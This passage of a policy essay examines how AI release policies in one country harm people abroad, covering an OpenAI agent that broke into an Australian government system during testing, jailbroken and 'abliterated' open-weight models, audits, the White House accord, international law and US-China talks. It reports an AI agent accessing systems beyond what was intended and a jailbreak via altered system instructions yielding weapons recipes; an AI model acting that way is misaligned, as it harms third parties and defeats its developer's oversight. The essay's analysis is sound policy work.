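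The Australian government was slow too. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI could also fairly point out that it had searched an enormous number of runs, found the break-in itself and reported it when no law required it to. But it took almost two months to notice the break-in and at least four more weeks to tell the victim, through an inbox meant for the general public.

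OpenAI had not released the agent, so a stricter release policy would not have prevented the incident, and it does not count towards the spillover from permissive release. A rule on how developers contain agents during training and testing might have prevented it, and a reporting rule would have shortened the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 72 hours of the day it documented it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency was still confirming the flaw in mid-September, so other attackers could presumably have used it during those weeks.

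The case is more useful as evidence about the developer. OpenAI was honest in the end, but it had failed to control its agent and was slow to warn the people affected. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that notification was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. By welcoming such a law, the companies concede that Australians should not have to depend on their good will.

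### From trusted developers to unknown users

Suppose a developer is perfectly responsible and 1,000 organisations deploy its model, each with a 99.9% chance of acting responsibly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one acts irresponsibly is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. To reduce that to 5%, each deployer's chance of acting irresponsibly would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,500. With 10,000 deployers at the original rate, at least one would almost certainly act irresponsibly.

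As with governments, the chance of at least one irresponsible deployer is lower if deployers tend to make the same mistakes, but the expected number among the 1,000 is still one. How much this matters depends on the harm. One more spammer makes little difference, whereas one group that gets useful help with a pathogen could do enormous damage.

The developer's conduct after release can change these odds only if it still controls access. Let *n* be the number of users, *p* the chance that each is irresponsible and *d* the share of irresponsible users whom the developer stops before they do harm. The chance that at least one gets through is

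1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]^*n*.

The table keeps *p* at 0.1% and uses invented values for the rest.

| Form of release | Users (*n*) | Share stopped in time (*d*) | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 1,000 | 0 | 63% |
| Hosted, open to the public | 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Hosted, vetted users only | 50 | 90% | 0.5% |

For the public hosted model, the chance depends heavily on the developer's competence. It would rise from 10% to 39% if the developer stopped only half of the irresponsible users. Vetted access, in which the developer checks applicants before letting them use a model or its less restricted version, mainly reduces *n*. It should also reduce *p*, although an approved organisation can still have a dishonest employee or have its password stolen. However, vetting also excludes most people who would have used the model well.

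In the open-weight case, *d* is zero no matter how responsible the developer is. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under that search term. Some of these must be duplicates or weak models, and Mindgard sells protection against such problems, but altered copies still appear easy to find.

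Mindgard also jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions, the text that tells a model how to respond. In about a week, its researcher had a version that gave bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. That version then set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. CBS News does not report that anyone checked whether the recipes would work. Mindgard told Moonshot about the jailbreak, but however seriously Moonshot took the warning, it could not have fixed the copies already on other people's computers.

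An open-weight developer's trustworthiness matters almost entirely before publication, when it decides what to remove from the training data, how hard to test the model and whether to publish at all. The argument from trust is weakest for open-weight releases, because people abroad must rely on a single decision.

Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that users' ability to remove safeguards from open-weight models does not make safety checks on those models pointless. He says people can also strip safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning or distilling them, yet nobody thinks hosted models should go without safeguards. He reports that the US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review covers models whose developers can still correct a mistake after release but omits those for which a check before release is the main protection.

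Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only where the developer has shown that the risks are manageable. This keeps much of what supporters of openness want, and it makes wider access depend on testing the model instead of trusting the developer.

### How much a clean record proves

A developer might ask governments to judge it by its past releases. Suppose it has released 20 models and none has led to a disaster. If each release had an independent chance *c* of causing one, the chance of no disasters in 20 releases would be (1 − *c*)^20, which is 5% when *c* is 14%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above 14% per release. To rule out a risk above 1%, the developer would need 299 releases without a disaster.

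A developer's track record is a limited guide to how it will handle new models, because each new model can do things that the old ones could not. A clean record with models that could not design a working cyberattack is weak evidence of how a developer would handle one that can. Records are much better evidence about frequent events, such as how quickly a company answers reports of abuse.

No developer can build a long enough record to show that it avoids rare disasters, so outsiders have to examine how it operates. External audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports can all help with this, but they don't address the risk that a trustworthy developer's users will misuse its models. Only control over access does that, by vetting users or monitoring a hosted service.

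An external auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work as the company claims. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the check because the auditor may want to be hired again. Common standards and revocable licences for auditors would help. According to Crowell & Moring, California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits. O'Neill warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that audits can also push professionals to satisfy the indicators instead of doing the job well. Similarly, a developer might train its models just to pass the auditor's tests.

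Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period and can examine models during training, which a visiting auditor may never get to do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for incidents like the one in Australia, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An evaluator might not have found the break-in any sooner among billions of runs, but could have pressed OpenAI to warn the Australians in August. But if their contract requires the company's permission to speak, people outside still have to trust the company.

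Incident reporting gives outsiders the facts after something has gone wrong. To be useful to people abroad, a reporting duty must set a deadline and require that foreign victims be told. Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that the recommendations he had accepted include mandatory reporting, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it.

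### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on how companies should control frontier models. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
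- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard, Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Its text says that making the steps law may make sense later. The companies have other reasons to comply, since investors and customers may punish a broken public promise. MacCarthy had argued in August that the separate government review of new models was voluntary in name only, because any company that refused could face export controls. Such a threat can make it more reasonable to rely on developers, but the US government decides when to use it and for whose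 benefit.

The accord includes people outside the United States among its beneficiaries. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's aim of a positive future for "the American people and the world". Some of the accord's controls would protect people abroad directly. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Unintended access of this kind is what went wrong in Australia. A control that stops an agent from breaking into a server works equally well in Australia and the United States.

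The accord gives people abroad much less help in finding out whether the companies keep this promise.

| Safeguard | What the accord provides | What people abroad can count on |
|---|---|---|
| External audit | An auditor or evaluator for each company | No right to see the findings, which go to the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Not required; Anthropic and OpenAI made separate pledges | Whatever the companies let the evaluators publish |
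| Incident reporting | Reports within the company | No duty to notify a foreign victim or government |
| Vetted access | Nothing | Each developer's own choice of whom to approve |

Two months later, the companies had mostly agreed on dates. Administration officials met them on 3 December, and the White House said that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA. The companies are also to announce, by then, a process for monitoring whether models enter systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. At the start of December, the accord had not yet given anyone outside the companies new evidence to rely on, though it is too early to say that it has failed.

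The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This could make restraint easier to sustain, since no company would have to be careful alone, but it could also get them sued. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that set the same standards for everyone would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves.

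The government has not published the framework for its own reviews of new models, which is a further obstacle. In September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to release it so that members of Congress could use it when drafting legislation. Keeping particular tests secret may be sensible, because a published list of dangerous prompts would help attackers, but secrecy about the general criteria is harder to defend. Without those criteria, a foreign government cannot tell what it means when a model has passed.

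A task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. He said it would work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but did not mention foreign governments.

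## What the permitting state owes people abroad and how they can protect themselves

Suppose a government lets a company publish a model's weights, and a gang in another country uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The gang is to blame, and the company may be too. The government attacked nobody and probably meant no harm, so whether it shares the blame depends on what it did, knew and could have done instead.

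### Causing, enabling, encouraging and failing to prevent

A government causes harm when its own officials do the damage, as when an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station. Release policy is irrelevant in such cases, because the agency would be just as responsible if it had used a bomb.

A government enables harm when it supplies the means and someone else misuses them. For example, a state laboratory might publish the weights of a model it trained, and criminals abroad might use them for fraud.

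Encouraging harm means giving others a reason to cause it. If a defence ministry offers contracts only to developers that drop their limits on spying on foreigners, it encourages that spying even if it never supplies a model.

Finally, a government fails to prevent harm when it could have stopped the harm but did not. For example, government testers might find that a private company's model can plan attacks on water systems, and officials with the power to stop the release might still allow it.

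A government with a permissive release policy is usually only failing to prevent any resulting harm, because a company builds and publishes the model. But if the law forbids publication and a minister grants an exemption, the government has removed an obstacle, which is closer to enabling the harm. A government that pays developers to publish weights does more than permit publication.

A government deserves blame for only some of the harms it might have stopped. The case is strongest if officials knew of the danger, had the legal power to act and could have done so without much difficulty or expense. But judging governments by what officials knew gives them a reason not to test models, since they can then plead ignorance of the dangers. A fair standard would therefore include what officials would have learned from reasonable tests.

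### "Someone else would have released it"

A government may reply that a rival would have released an equally capable model anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. People used a similar argument to defend British arms supplies to South Africa.

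If "someone else would do it anyway" is a valid defence, it also excuses a hired killer, since someone will always take the job. Yet Glover thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find the defence very hard to refute.

Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons to show why the common reply, "What if everyone did the same?", doesn't help. If every scientist took such a job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, again nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can lead to dangerous advice, such as telling one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

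Glover finds side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research instead, and his refusal may make such work a little less respectable. He can also criticise weapons scientists without looking like a hypocrite. A government that refuses to permit a release likewise denies others a precedent and can object more credibly when they permit one. But Glover accepts that side effects do not always defeat the defence, for instance if the scientist has no influence and a large family to support. A small country might say something similar about its influence on other governments, but the United States and China could not.

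Some harms are too small to notice individually. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's essay, gives pollution as a typical case. AI-assisted fraud could be another. If 20 published models each make fraud slightly cheaper, the effect of any one release may be undetectable, but each still contributes to the total.

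The principle does not apply where harm has a sharp threshold. A candidate who wins an election by 1,000 votes would still have won with one vote fewer. If one published model already gives everyone all the help they need with a particular attack, a second model does not increase the danger of that attack. The defence is then a good answer to the charge of causing additional harm.

The argument that a rival would release a similar model anyway is weaker when the rival's model does not exist yet, because a release that makes an ability available a few months early is still responsible for the extra harm done in that time. The argument is also weaker if the rival's model would have been less harmful.

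The defence also has a problem when two governments use it. Suppose each permits the release of an equally capable model, and 100 units of harm follow. If only one had been strict, criminals would have done the same damage with the other country's model, so each policy taken alone has a spillover of zero. But if both had been strict, there would have been no harm. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, each government can still be at fault. The defence is especially weak for a government that turned down a rival's offer to restrict such releases together.

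### Complicity without making a difference

A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if another driver was waiting round the corner. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, where no single aircrew much affected the outcome.

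A government that approves the sale of a surveillance model to a foreign police force, intending to help it track dissidents, takes part in the arrests that follow. This is true even if a competitor would have made the sale, which may show that the approval caused no additional arrests. A government that merely lets a company publish weights usually has no such intention, so it may be negligent without being an accomplice.

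Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another state do something that would be unlawful for both. According to the Commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential, so the existence of another supplier is not a complete defence. The helping state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act. The article covers help to other states, not to criminal gangs, and a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own. Permitting the publication of model weights would therefore rarely make a state complicit under Article 16.

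A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm it was not complicit in. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Serbia had neither committed the genocide at Srebrenica nor been complicit in it, but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. The Court said Serbia could not escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. But it awarded no financial compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have prevented the killings.

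### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

No treaty comparable to the Genocide Convention requires states to prevent harm from AI releases. The closest general rule comes from disputes about pollution.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States brought its complaint against Canada. An arbitral tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, and in 1941 it ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. A state could therefore be held responsible for what it let a private business do.

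Later courts developed this into a duty of due diligence. A state must make a serious effort to prevent significant cross-border harm, but it is not required to succeed. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river, the ICJ held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not broken its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore be at fault for how it makes a decision even if no damage is proven.

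The ICJ applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It unanimously held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and called the standard stringent because of the seriousness of the threat. The diligence required depends partly on a state's capabilities and on current scientific knowledge. A state may break the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and the Court said that conduct such as granting fossil fuel exploration licences could be wrongful.

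The Court said that a state injured by greenhouse gas emissions can invoke the responsibility of any state that has broken its duty, even if others contributed. A state cannot excuse itself by saying that every country emits and that its own emissions make little difference. To obtain compensation, though, the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses.

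### What is unsettled about AI

By analogy, a government that hosts frontier developers would have to find out what their models can do, set reasonable conditions and warn countries at risk. But the ICJ's opinion is not binding and concerns the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that do harm through their "physical consequences". That clearly includes an explosion at a chemical plant, but it may not include a model that helps a criminal write malicious code, even if the code eventually stops a hospital's ventilators.

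States also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it is. The United Kingdom has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule, and the United States has taken a similar position. Even the duty that the first three recognize mainly concerns attacks that use a state's territory or infrastructure. If someone in a third country downloads a model and uses it in an attack, that attack may never pass through the country that permitted the model's release.

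Another difficulty is that most of the harm from releasing a model depends on a criminal choosing to misuse it, whereas smoke from a smelter does damage on its own. A state could still have a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse, but courts would have to decide how specific the warning must be, since knowing that some user will commit fraud is different from knowing that a model can design a particular weapon.

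It is also unclear what effort would be enough. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when developers may publish the weights of an advanced model. Without such a standard, a state accused of negligence can say that it did what most others do. The case might also never reach the ICJ, since neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general compulsory jurisdiction.

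### Decisions that people abroad had no vote on

Voters can try to replace a government whose AI release policy they dislike, but people abroad cannot. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin showed that this principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

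A government may reasonably put its own citizens first when it spends money or builds schools. It is harder to justify exposing foreigners to danger for its citizens' benefit, especially if the foreigners share little of that benefit. Foreigners' lack of a vote also counts against restricting their access to AI. For example, foreign customers had no say when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off their access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

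A government can respect people abroad without giving them a vote by counting harms and benefits to them in its assessments, notifying other governments before a dangerous release, and listening to their objections. The law on cross-border pollution already requires some of these steps. Notice would be most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### What other countries can do

Countries that receive a model can protect themselves before the law develops, but most of their options work better against hosted models than open-weight ones.

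| Remedy | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on an open-weight model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops most casual use inside the country | Can block download sites, but not existing copies | Lawful users lose access |
| Conditions on market access | Can change the service or its safeguards | Can influence tests before publication, but cannot recall weights | Developers may avoid small markets |
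| Liability | Provider is identifiable and may have records | Hard to trace the harm through later modifications | Legal and insurance costs; weak help for poor victims |
| Controls on hosting and distribution | Cloud companies can cut off resellers | Make copies harder to find and run at scale | Checks on lawful users; fewer places to run models |
| Tiered release standards | Vetted users first, wider access later | Weights published only after the model passes tests | Delay, especially for people who cannot get vetted |
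| Agreements between states | Common tests and warnings of incidents | Could prevent publication in several countries at once | Slow, and powerful states may set the terms |

A government can block a model quickly, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, and can use the block to bargain for safeguards. But a block does little to protect residents from attackers abroad, who can still use the model, and determined users at home can get around it by disguising their location. It also deprives residents of the model's benefits.

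### Conditions on market access

The EU has the strongest means of imposing conditions on foreign developers. Under the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative must supply documents to the Commission and cooperate with it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model.

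These powers can also affect open-weight models, but mostly before publication. Özcan and colleagues note that, because such models are hard to monitor after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on informing the companies that build on their models. A criminal who runs a copy outside the EU does not have to comply with any of these measures.

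Smaller countries have much less leverage. Suppose meeting a country's conditions costs a developer $5 million a year. The developer will comply to keep a market that earns $200 million in profit, but not one that earns $2 million. A small country that copied the EU's rules and demanded its own tests could lose access to the model. It could avoid much of that risk by accepting the tests developers have already done for the EU, but it would then depend on European officials to notice dangers that matter mainly elsewhere, such as unsafe answers in a language few Europeans speak.

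### Liability across borders

Liability could compensate victims and give developers a reason to take care, but only if victims can bring a claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can hold the company liable, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable. The victim may have to establish which country's courts can hear the case and whose law applies before anyone considers the advice itself.

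These obstacles weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a release would do $10 million of damage abroad, and a $2 million safeguard would prevent it. If victims have a 5% chance of winning full compensation, the developer can expect to pay $500,000, so it saves money by leaving out the safeguard. The developer has a financial reason to add the safeguard only if the victims' chance is above 20%.

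Even foreign governments can find it difficult to sue successfully. Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case in 2025. A federal law protects gun makers from most such suits, and the Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales. The permitting state can thus expose people abroad to a risk and also limit their legal remedies.

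The EU's new product liability rules let victims claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe when the manufacturer is outside the EU. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU never adopted a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

Tran examines other ways to compensate victims, including strict liability, which does not require them to prove that the developer was careless, and funds that pool contributions. Laws on nuclear accidents combine strict liability with "channelling", which makes the plant's operator alone liable for the damage. Channelling fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the provider still operates a hosted model, whereas many strangers may have modified published weights. A fund could help when nobody can tell which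 model an attacker used, but careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless contributions reflected risk.

The right arrangement also depends on the kind of harm. Private insurers can price losses with identifiable victims, such as a business that acts on a chatbot's false answer. The losses from an attack that disables infrastructure in several countries might exceed what insurers can pay. Tran warns that relying on private insurance would leave people worse protected in countries with weak insurance markets, including many poorer ones. Public money could cover what insurance doesn't, but taxpayers would then bear risks that private companies created for profit.

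### Distribution controls and release standards

A government can also regulate the companies that distribute or run models. It could require model-sharing sites to remove copies altered to help with attacks, and cloud companies to check customers who rent large amounts of computing power. These rules would make the biggest open-weight models harder to misuse, but would have much less effect on small models that run on a personal computer.

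American chip controls show how such measures can affect countries other than their main target. According to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a special US licence, except for American companies. The US government suspected these countries of passing on restricted chips to China or renting it large amounts of computing power. Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to the Southeast Asian countries. A Thai university that wants to run a model for its own research may therefore have to wait or pay more, although it has no part in the dispute.

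Tiered release standards apply earlier and can be more selective. A developer might first give a model to vetted hospitals and security teams, then offer a public hosted service, and publish the weights only if tests show that the remaining danger is low. This gives defenders time to prepare. But users in poorer countries may have fewer contacts with developers and find it harder to pass vetting, so they could wait longest for access. Reserving places for them in the first stage would shorten that wait.

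A standard also has to cover the countries where capable developers work. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration that supported open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues observe that the declaration did not address the particular risks of advanced models, and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the developers able to build the most dangerous models. Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

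*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither commits a government to restrict a release.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, the US government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. A stolen model and a market crash caused by AI would call for different experts.

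*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that China and the United States use their next meeting to agree on what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents and let more countries be heard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

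Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

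*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of 4 December, there seemed to be no public account of whether it had happened or what it had achieved.

Abiri argued against a regulatory race in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, and in a 2026 Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model. Those talks would help people abroad more than a hotline would. Even a modest agreement, such as requiring a month of tests for cyber and biological dangers before anyone publishes weights, would apply while both governments could still stop the release. It would also weaken the excuse that the other country would have released the model anyway.

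Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A narrower agreement would still need a way to check compliance, and governments might fear that inspections would expose their companies' secrets.

An agreement between the two powers could also leave other countries out. The two powers might restrict access to protect their own lead, or accept risks that fall mainly on others. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Xi and Trump were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Brazil, India and Indonesia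 could press for notice of dangerous releases and continued access to safe ones.
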